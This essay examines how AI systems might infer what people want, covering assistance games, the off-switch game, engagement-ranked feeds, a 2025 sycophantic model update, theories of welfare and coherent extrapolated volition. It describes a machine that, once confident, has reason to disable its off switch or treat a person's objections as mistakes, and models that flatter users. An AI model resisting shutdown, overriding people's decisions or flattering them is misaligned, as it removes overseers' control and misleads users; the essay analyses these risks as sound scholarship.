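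In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, and the robot learns only that *θ* is above a half. If it started by treating all values of *θ* as equally likely, it then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that knows she is teaching can infer that she wants a mixture. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her best first move is therefore to make one of each, which an observer would misread if they took it as plain evidence of her taste.

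RLHF is a narrow assistance game in which the person can only say which of two things she prefers. Richer games are much harder to solve. The robot's best plan depends on the past only through its current beliefs about *θ*, which simplifies the problem, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning as too slow to use while a robot is running. The paper gives an exact solution for cases where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games that, in the long run, do at least about 63% as well as the best pair of strategies. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false.

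According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments mostly used small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper instead studies building in a world like the game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But knowing what someone wants to build is still very different from knowing whether Ana would rather sleep.

### Why a machine would wait, and when it would stop waiting

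Assistance games make Russell's second principle, that the machine should be uncertain about what people want, precise enough to test. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose Ana's assistant is considering cancelling her Saturday plans so that she can catch up on sleep. It estimates a 60% chance that cancelling would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. If the assistant cancels at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for Ana to decide, and she knows what is good for her, she lets it go ahead in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so the average value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant does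 better by waiting because it learns from her decision whether cancelling is good for her.

This holds whatever else the assistant believes, as long as Ana always decides correctly and the assistant thinks the action could be good or bad. It also depends on the assistant treating her decision about the switch as evidence about what she wants. If it thought the switch went off for reasons unrelated to her preferences, waiting would never be worth more than the better of the other two options.

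If the assistant is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses by waiting if it also thinks Ana might say no by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of what a person wants has no reason to defer to her unless she is perfectly rational.

Between these extremes, whether the assistant waits depends on how likely it and Ana each are to be wrong. In the Saturday example, suppose Ana decides wrongly with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 40%. If the assistant is 95% sure that cancelling is good for her, waiting is better only if *e* is below 5%. With equal stakes like these, the assistant defers to Ana only when it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

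Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is

*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*.

Here *s* is the average rate at which the person's willingness to let the robot proceed increases with the action's value to her, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain about the action's value, if her decisions follow what is good for her. It has more reason to go ahead when it has a strong opinion about the action. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. The car should know what to do and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

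Later work extends the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

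Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine becomes less useful if designers make it extremely unsure of everything, and that it is most useful to people when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. They also admit that the off switch is the only source of information in their game. A machine that could learn about Ana in some other way might disable the switch first, find out what she wanted, and then decide.

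This is a good reason for a machine to defer early on, but it gets weaker as the machine learns, which is a problem if what it learns is false. After ten nights, the assistant in the earlier example assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to Ana preferring videos, because its model of how she makes mistakes is wrong. When she asks it to turn the videos off, it has grounds to treat the request as another mistake. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on modeling her mistakes correctly.

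### The same behaviour, the opposite goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing a person's behaviour, for however long, is not enough to identify her errors. They model a person as a reward function, which measures how good each action is for her, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, forgetfulness and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

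Suppose a video is worth 3 to Ana, going to bed is worth 1, and she always picks the option worth most. She watches the video. She would also watch it if the video were worth −3 to her, going to bed were worth −1, and she always picked the option worth least.

The same trick works for any explanation of anyone's behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, the two reversals cancel, and the new explanation predicts the same action in every situation, including those nobody has seen yet. A person who pursues a goal well therefore behaves the same as one who pursues the opposite goal equally badly. Asking people what they want doesn't help, because answering a question is also behaviour. If the first Ana says that she wants to watch a video, the second says so too, because she picks the answer with the lowest reward for her.

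Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify Ana's preferences by picking the simplest explanation that fits her choices, as scientists usually do with competing theories. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the signs of both her preferences and her way of choosing takes only a line or two of code, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Two of the simplest explanations are that Ana wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and that she wants nothing and just behaves this way.

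The sensible explanation is probably longer than these. To say that Ana wants sleep but gives in at night, the program has to specify when she gives in and by how much. Real biases are also messy. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for things, more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are always more complex, but they give only informal arguments for this. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest. Their basic result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture or on the choice of language.

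Nobody believes that Ana has spent her life skilfully making herself miserable, but the proof shows that our reason for rejecting this idea doesn't come from observing her. It comes from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

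People don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant can safely rule out that Ana wants to be miserable. Deciding whether her late nights are a weakness or a considered choice is much harder, and the proof shows that the assistant can't do this from her behaviour without some assumption about her.

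### Mistakes as a sensible use of limited thought

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assumption is that people are resource-rational, meaning they make sensible use of their limited time, memory and attention. Many apparent errors then make sense. Someone who acts out of habit saves the effort of planning, and someone who shares a false story may not have thought it worth checking. An AI system can use this assumption by treating an explanation of a person's behavior as more likely when it requires less computation from that person.

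This gives the system a reason to reject the reversed Ana. To choose the worst option every time, she would need to compare her options as carefully as someone choosing the best, and a person with limited capacity for thought would not sensibly put that effort into choosing badly. The view also gives more weight to choices that people make after thinking for longer. Ana planned her early night at noon, but she kept watching after midnight, when she was tired and the next video started by itself. The assistant should therefore take her plan more seriously than her late-night watching.

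Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this kind of reply. They thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't. The second objection applies to the claim that our biases were the best policy in our ancestors' environment. It has less force against the more modest claim that thinking takes effort and people try not to waste it, because that claim doesn't depend on what people's goals are.

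The reply supplies the kind of assumption the proof shows is necessary, so it doesn't need to refute the proof. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this assumption partly on normative grounds, because it treats people as rational creatures who sometimes make mistakes. It seems to work best for mistakes that more thought would have prevented, such as forgetting an appointment or misjudging a chess position. It helps less with Ana, who understands what she will lose by watching another video. Knowing the limits on her thinking doesn't tell us which of her judgements should have authority.

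### Clicks and flattery

Companies train systems on whatever signals they have, even though philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of error. Many social media companies treat a click, a reply or a long pause over a post as a sign that the user wants to see more like it. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

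Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this gives people what they say they want. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

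The comparison with recent tweets makes this study better than most. If someone follows angry people, she will see angry tweets whatever the algorithm does. By comparing two selections for the same person, Milli and colleagues could measure what the algorithm added. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent ones |
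|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of her own side | +0.08 |

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets. So for political tweets, people's behaviour and their answers led to different conclusions about whether they preferred the algorithm's selection.

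People's answers may be wrong, since they may be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they enjoy arguments. When Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that people said they valued most, it was less angry and less partisan, but it also seemed to contain more that agreed with what they already thought. The study shows that a company makes a substantial assumption when it treats engagement as preference, but it can't show which feed people would choose on reflection. The effects are moderate and come from one site in one month.

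The gap also appears outside politics. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. They regard engagement as at best an indirect guide to values, and attribute the misalignment to tensions within engagement itself. If they are right, a better algorithm for predicting clicks would not remove the misalignment.

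OpenAI's experience with an update to GPT-4o suggests that asking people what they think of the result isn't a sufficient remedy. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from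 that of the other changes.

Controlled studies add support to the claim that ratings reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

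Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, perhaps partly because they disliked arguing with a machine. They also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased, which suggests that many didn't realise they were being flattered.

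Flattery is a harder case than the Twitter feed. On Twitter, what people did differed from what they said, so a company could consult both. With a flattering assistant the two agree, because people choose it and also say it is better. If Ana told such an assistant about a quarrel with her sister, it would take her side, and she would give it a thumbs-up.

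## Whether satisfying a preference benefits the person who has it

An assistant that takes Ana's side in every quarrel may be bad for her, even though it gives her what she chooses and says she prefers. Someone might still think AI should satisfy her preferences, for one of three reasons. They might believe that her good simply consists in getting what she prefers. They might believe that it consists in something else, but that she usually knows what is good for her, so her preference is evidence of it. Or they might believe that the decision is hers to make, whether or not she makes it well.

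These reasons mostly support the same action until the AI system knows that the person is mistaken. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Suppose the AI assistant responsible for sending her wedding invitations knows this.

If her good consists in getting what she prefers, the wedding does her some good, and the assistant must weigh that against her other preferences that the marriage would frustrate. If her preference is only evidence of what is good for her, it should carry no weight, because the assistant has better evidence. If the decision is hers, the assistant should tell her what it knows and, if she still wants to marry him, send the invitations.

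The choice between these reasons matters more as AI systems improve. As in the off-switch game, a machine that treats preferences only as evidence has less reason to defer to people as it learns more. Russell's argument that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives doesn't weaken as the machine learns, but it doesn't show that people benefit from achieving those objectives.

### What the theory claims

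According to the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, a person's life goes better just to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes this theory from two rivals. On mental state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have experiences such as pleasure. On objective list theories, they are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they want them.

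A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers happens, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or find out. A mother who wants her daughter to be safe while travelling has what she wants if the daughter is safe, even if no message gets through. The mother doesn't have what she wants if the daughter is in danger and an assistant forges messages to keep the mother happy. Most people would not want such an assistant, which counts in favour of the theory that satisfying preferences benefits people and against mental state theories.

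The theory's main attraction is that it doesn't impose anyone else's ideal of a good life. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, desire-based theories rest on the intuition that we shouldn't judge a life by ends completely alien to the person living it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, also finds it appealing to think that a person's good depends on something in herself. If it didn't, she might ask why she should take an interest in her own good. One could answer that people have a separate desire to pursue their good, whatever it turns out to be, but Loeb replies that it is unclear why anyone would have such a desire.

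Engineers have a further reason to like the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being. An assistant that satisfies preferences seems to need only data, whereas somebody has to write an objective list of what is good for people before an assistant can work from it. But adopting the theory means making a claim about what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few people think satisfying just any preference contributes to well-being, though a number of authors defend refined versions of the theory.

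### Petrol, a stranger, a sacrifice and a lawn

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to pour from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. He prefers drinking what is in the bottle to leaving it alone, but drinking it would make him very ill.

A defender of the simple theory can reply, following Christopher Heathwood (2005), that satisfying an ill-informed preference can frustrate weightier ones, such as the man's preference not to be poisoned. With invented numbers, he might gain 2 by drinking from the bottle and lose 100 by falling ill. This reply correctly implies that drinking is bad for him overall, but it also implies that the petrol is good for him in one small respect, which is hard to believe. The reply also works only if he has separate desires that we can add up. If a preference is a single overall judgement, as Hausman argues, the man's judgement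 favours drinking.

Many who hold that satisfying a person's preferences benefits them count only informed preferences, meaning those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts. For example, a man might want to drink from a bottle because he doesn't know that its contents are harmful. His desire to drink wouldn't count, because he wouldn't have it if he knew. But this means judging how well his life goes by preferences he may never have had.

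Counting only informed preferences doesn't resolve a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. Out of sympathy, he strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers, and Parfit never hears about it. His desire was sincere, rested on no factual mistake, and was satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his life went better as a result.

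One restriction Parfit discusses counts only preferences about one's own life, but it is hard to say which preferences those are. A father who wants his children to flourish has a preference about their lives, while a father who wants to have been a good parent has one about his own, though much the same events could satisfy both. An assistant following this restriction would have to treat the two men differently because of how they phrased what they want. Some philosophers instead count a satisfied preference only if the person knows it has been satisfied. This also handles the case of the stranger, but it implies that the traveller's mother gains nothing from her daughter's safety until a message arrives.

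Self-sacrifice is harder to accommodate. Suppose a woman takes a second job so that her brother can finish his degree. She knows that she will lose sleep and several friendships and that her health will suffer, but she prefers to do it anyway. We would normally say that she has made herself worse off to help him. But if whatever she prefers with full information is best for her, she has made herself better off, and it was no sacrifice. On Hausman's account, a preference is a judgement that already includes whatever the person gives up, so the same would follow for anything anyone knowingly chose.

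Her ranking of the two lives with her brother left out isn't the preference she acts on. And if we ask her to rank them by how good they would be for her, we are using the notion of a person's good that the theory was supposed to explain.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood proposes to count only desires for things that genuinely attract a person. Someone who has promised to attend a dull meeting may want to go only in the sense that he is disposed to. The woman may want her second job in the same way, and be attracted instead to an evening with her friends. The distinction is sensible, but it makes welfare harder to infer from behaviour, because her choice of job shows what she is disposed to pursue and not whether it attracts her. It also doesn't exclude wholehearted sacrifices. If nothing attracts her more than her brother's success, the theory still implies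 that the second job is good for her.

A theory that did classify the job as a sacrifice would raise a different problem, because an assistant that pursued only her welfare might then hide the vacancy from her. Consequentialists have typically thought that well-being is what we ought to promote on someone's behalf. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, points out that the plausibility of this view depends on what well-being is. The more of a person's concerns we exclude from her good, the less plausible it is that an assistant should pursue only her good.

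None of these restrictions excludes the preference of a man in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. We can suppose that he knows what else he could do, that his preference concerns his own life, and that counting grass genuinely attracts him. Rawls says he would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis, but he accepts that if there is none, counting grass is this man's good.

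Objective list theorists can treat this conclusion as a refutation of the theory, but its defenders can just as reasonably accept it. The theory appealed to them because it doesn't impose other people's ideals on anyone, and the grass-counter is the person most likely to face that. An assistant that followed the theory would help him find better lawns, while one that followed an objective list might try to interest him in people. It isn't obvious which assistant would be better, and more facts about him wouldn't settle the question.

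### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and Michael McPherson argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that preferring something never makes it good for the person, whatever conditions we put on the preference. On their evidential view, people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will benefit them. They intend this view to hold whatever welfare turns out to be.

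The view handles the difficult cases. The man with the petrol is a poor judge of what is in the bottle. Parfit wasn't trying to benefit himself when he hoped the stranger would recover, and neither was the woman when she took the second job. The view doesn't need to restrict which preferences count, because a preference that fails either condition isn't good evidence of what benefits the person.

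Fumagalli objects that the view applies less widely than it first appears, since Hausman himself accepts that the two conditions often don't both hold. Fumagalli also objects that it is hard to check whether preferences are good evidence of welfare without a theory of what welfare is. Hausman and McPherson reply that everybody knows health, happiness and enjoyment generally make a life better, and that this is enough for now. It does seem enough to judge the case of the bottle of petrol. But Fumagalli is right that it doesn't help when theories of welfare disagree, as they do about the grass-counter.

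For an AI system, the more worrying feature of the evidential view is that a well-informed machine can take a person's preference into account and still conclude that another option is better for them. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that savings plan A is better for a man than plan B. He prefers B, and on questions like this he picks the better plan 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, his preference lowers the assistant's confidence in A to 69%, so the assistant still judges A better.

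The man is a good judge of savings plans, but the assistant is a better one. An assistant that respects his preference only as evidence of what is good for him therefore has no reason to let him have plan B. If we think the assistant should let him have plan B, we must think the decision is his.

### Informed preferences and their critics

Fumagalli's own view is that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. He distinguishes this from a simpler version of the theory and from a much more demanding one. The table sets out the versions and applies them to a woman who wants to read a detective novel. The last row covers a variant of the demanding version in which her idealised self advises her but need not share her tastes.

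| Version | What makes *X* better for her than *Y* | Is the novel good for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | She prefers *X* to *Y* | Yes |
| Informed preferences | She prefers *X* to *Y* on the basis of accurate information and careful judgement | Yes, if she knows what sort of book it is |
| Ideal preferences | She would prefer *X* to *Y* with complete information and unlimited powers of thought | No, since she would know who did it |
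| Ideal advisor | With complete information, she would prefer *X* to *Y* for herself as she actually is | Yes |

Both the informed and ideal versions also require some consistency, such as transitivity. Fumagalli thinks the informed version can require more or less information depending on the person and the choice, and can allow some inconsistency. This is sensible, since choosing a novel doesn't require expertise in papermaking, but someone must still decide how much information is enough.

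The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that the theory assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser inside each person who is held back by bias. There is no general reason to think such an agent exists. But if the informed preferences are only hypothetical, it is unclear how they bear on the actual person's welfare. Fumagalli replies that we can ascribe informed preferences without believing in an inner agent, and points to a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel.

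Their method treats one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose someone takes whichever of two phone contracts the shop lists first. Her choices conflict when the order changes, so the method can't determine which contract is better for her. If she took the more expensive one because she misread the price, Bernheim would count that as a demonstrable mistake and set the choice aside. This requires only knowing the price and predicting what she would have chosen if she had read it correctly, without assuming that she has a hidden ranking of phone contracts.

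Critics also doubt that anyone can reconstruct informed preferences, because the same choices often fit several reconstructions. Fumagalli accepts that this can happen but thinks people are rarely so inconsistent that economists can learn nothing about their preferences. Economists can use evidence such as eye-tracking data on which options a person looked at, or factual questions that test whether she understood the choice. If the amount she will pay for something varies with how a seller presents it, economists can still find the lowest and highest amounts. In experiments, people who saw that their choices were intransitive were often willing to revise them.

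These are good replies, and they show that the theory can guide economists in many ordinary cases. But they succeed partly by leaving hard cases unanswered. Ana isn't misreading anything when she chooses a video after midnight, and she chooses differently at noon, so Bernheim and Rangel's method wouldn't determine which option is better for her.

Other critics object that the theory's defenders use "preference" for different things, such as choices and mental attitudes. Fumagalli answers that different conceptions suit different purposes, and that the theory's conditions already rule some out. Thoma suggests looking behind preferences to the more fundamental desires people reason from. Fumagalli replies that those desires may also be vague, and that a desire can still need correction even if someone's reasoning starts from it.

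The most important objection is that finding out what someone would prefer if she were informed is different from finding out what is good for her. Fumagalli answers that every theory of welfare has contested cases, and that many informed preferences plainly concern things that matter to a person's life. This reply is weaker than the others, because we would expect informed preferences to match welfare in the uncontested cases even if they were only good evidence of it. That match gives economists a reason to use informed preferences, but it doesn't show that welfare consists in satisfying them.

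### The fully informed self

Many philosophers go further and ask what a person would prefer if she knew everything relevant. Richard Arneson (1989) starts from what she would prefer after deliberating calmly, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. He adds a second stage, in which she also considers how resistant her actual preferences are to change. His example is a birthday present. The recipient might prefer a volume of Shelley to cheap wine if he were ideally informed, but if his actual tastes aren't going to change, someone who wants to benefit him should probably buy the wine.

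Peter Railton's version, quoted in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), gets a similar result by treating the idealised person as an adviser. On this view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie might not be thirsty, but he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

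This is an obvious improvement for milk and detective novels, but whole lives are harder for the adviser to judge. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, because to compare two lives fairly the adviser must know what each is like for the person living it, and a description may not be enough. For example, someone who grew up in a small religious community may never have thought seriously about leaving. Part of what her life is like for her is that she doesn't see other lives as options. An adviser who has vividly experienced a thousand other lives can't experience hers in that way. If the adviser first forgets the other lives, it can experience hers, but it then has to remember them all again to compare them. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel writes that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping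 our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, objects that the actual person may not recognise the fully informed person's judgements as authoritative. We take a friend's advice partly because we trust how she reacts to what she knows. Full information would change a person's reactions as well as her knowledge, and Loeb thinks it would change her so much that it is hard to see why the fully informed person's wishes, even those on the actual person's behalf, should bear on the actual person's good. These objections hardly affect Lonnie's case, where he needs one fact about milk, but they are much stronger when the adviser has to decide whether he should have become a monk.

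David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that a person's preferences determine her good should want to idealise them. We trust a careful observer with a good clock because there is a separate fact about the time, which she is likely to get right. But if preferences determine what is good for someone, there is no separate fact about her good for better preferences to track. One reasonable answer is that a preference formed in ignorance is often for something unavailable. The woman in Sobel's example wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, which she can't have, and information helps to identify what she would actually be getting. But this answer justifies only correcting her factual mistakes. It doesn't explain why we should consult a calmer or kinder version of her.

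### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for building an AI around idealised wishes needs this further step. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A only because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's wish for box B his "volition".

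Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should start by working out the volition of humankind. It would model what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes converge, and would also use them to decide how to carry out and interpret the extrapolation. He intended this procedure as a first step that could be replaced or switched off in line with people's extrapolated wishes.

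Yudkowsky illustrates knowing more with the diamond, and being more the person one wished to be with an example in which Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition, although Fred has made no factual mistake like the one about the boxes.

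Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can go badly:

- **Spread** is the extent to which the result is unpredictable. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is the extent to which his wishes conflict. He might not want the banana if he got it, and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would accept the correct box at once, might need years of education to accept some other results, and would find the most distant ones incomprehensible.

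The AI should need much less agreement and certainty to prevent something than to bring something about. In Yudkowsky's example, our distant future selves are 80% likely to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If what people would want is too unpredictable or contradictory, an early version of the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer, or shut itself down rather than guess.

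The proposal is more cautious than its reputation suggests, and parts of it anticipate the objections to idealised advisers. Yudkowsky's notion of distance comes close to measuring what worries Rosati, since it tracks how far a result has moved beyond what the actual person could recognise as hers. But he doesn't think actual people should always have a veto, because if moral progress is possible, the people who need it most may be the least able to recognise it. He asks us to imagine Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

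Views about slavery and marriage have changed since 1800, but we can call the change progress only because we already have a view about both. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know the solution to a mathematical puzzle. If the hunter-gatherer learned enough, he might come to share the scientist's interest. But it would be odd to conclude that he had wanted to solve the puzzle all along, or that solving it for him now would benefit him.

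*Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post that discusses Sobel's 1994 article, also reports the objection that idealising preferences makes sense only if there is an independent truth to track. The post leaves open whether this matters for Yudkowsky's proposal. It seems to, because for Yudkowsky the right answer is the one he would give if he knew more and had grown in the ways he describes. He doesn't treat that answer as evidence of an independent truth. So the choice of extrapolation procedure can't be justified by its accuracy in tracking such a truth, and has to be justified in some other way.

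### Where there is nothing to predict

Even a sufficiently intelligent AI that modelled each of us in great detail might not overcome these difficulties, because what a person would want after learning more can depend on the order in which she learns it. Suppose Clara is deciding whether to enter a convent. In one extrapolation, she lives there for ten years, comes to value obedience, and then reads the critics of religious life and finds them shallow. In another, she reads the critics first, comes to value independence, and then finds ten years in the convent stifling. The two Claras give opposite advice, although both have read the same books and lived in the same place, and neither has made a mistake of fact or logic.

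A perfect predictor would forecast both outcomes correctly. That still wouldn't establish which was Clara's informed preference, because "what Clara would prefer if she were fully informed" doesn't specify the order in which she gets the information. More computing power can make the prediction for each order more accurate, but it can't determine which order to use.

Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers two different situations. In the first, the AI assigns a 60% chance to Clara's choosing the convent because it has too little data about her, and more data may move that figure to 95% or 5%. In the second, the AI has simulated a thousand different orders in which Clara could learn things, and 600 of the resulting Claras favour the convent. A better simulation would confirm the 600. The AI could follow the majority, but the size of the majority depends on which orders we included and how much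 weight we gave each. Somebody has to decide that, just as somebody had to decide how much weight to give security and music in choosing between a law career and the clarinet.

Letting Clara choose the procedure doesn't fully solve the problem. She may be as undecided about how to make up her mind as she is about the convent, and she may choose a procedure that a better-informed Clara would regret. If we let the better-informed Clara choose instead, we must already have decided how to inform her. A machine could break this circle by stopping at some point and treating Clara's choice there as final, but it would then be waiting for her to decide rather than predicting what she would decide.

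All sensible procedures may lead to roughly the same place. Nobody has shown this, and the fact that people's values often depend on whom they met first is some evidence against it. Partial agreement is more likely. None of the thousand Claras would want to drink petrol, and few would want to spend the next ten years being lied to. An AI could treat one option as better for her only when all or nearly all of her idealised selves preferred it, much as a set of utility functions can rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. This would protect Clara from plain disasters and leave the decision about the convent to her, which fits Yudkowsky's idea that extrapolated wishes should be better at preventing things than at steering people.

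### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone for her own good, against her will or without her consent. Critics of informed-preference theories, including Sugden, argue that these theories lead economists to endorse unjustified paternalism. Fumagalli leaves this charge for another article. It isn't strictly an objection to a theory of welfare, because showing that the wedding would be bad for the woman in Sobel's example doesn't show that her assistant may deliberately lose the invitations. An objective list theorist could also support too little or too much interference, depending on what he believes about her right to decide.

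Appealing to informed preferences makes it easier to excuse overruling someone. An assistant that overrules a person to protect an item on an objective list has to admit that it is overruling her. One that acts on its prediction of what she would want if she were better informed can claim to be doing what she really wants, even while she protests. It can also treat her protest as more evidence that she is badly informed. She then has no way to win the argument, because anything she says relies on the judgement the assistant already doubts.

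Yudkowsky thinks humans shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view should stand. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

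Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a powerful AI. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish and kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting him. The example is effective because obedience isn't neutral when the servant can grant any wish. But it supports refusing a fatal wish more clearly than it supports granting a different wish that Fred never made.

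John Stuart Mill discussed a simpler case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks an officer may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide whether to cross. Mill makes an exception for people who can't use their judgement properly, such as children.

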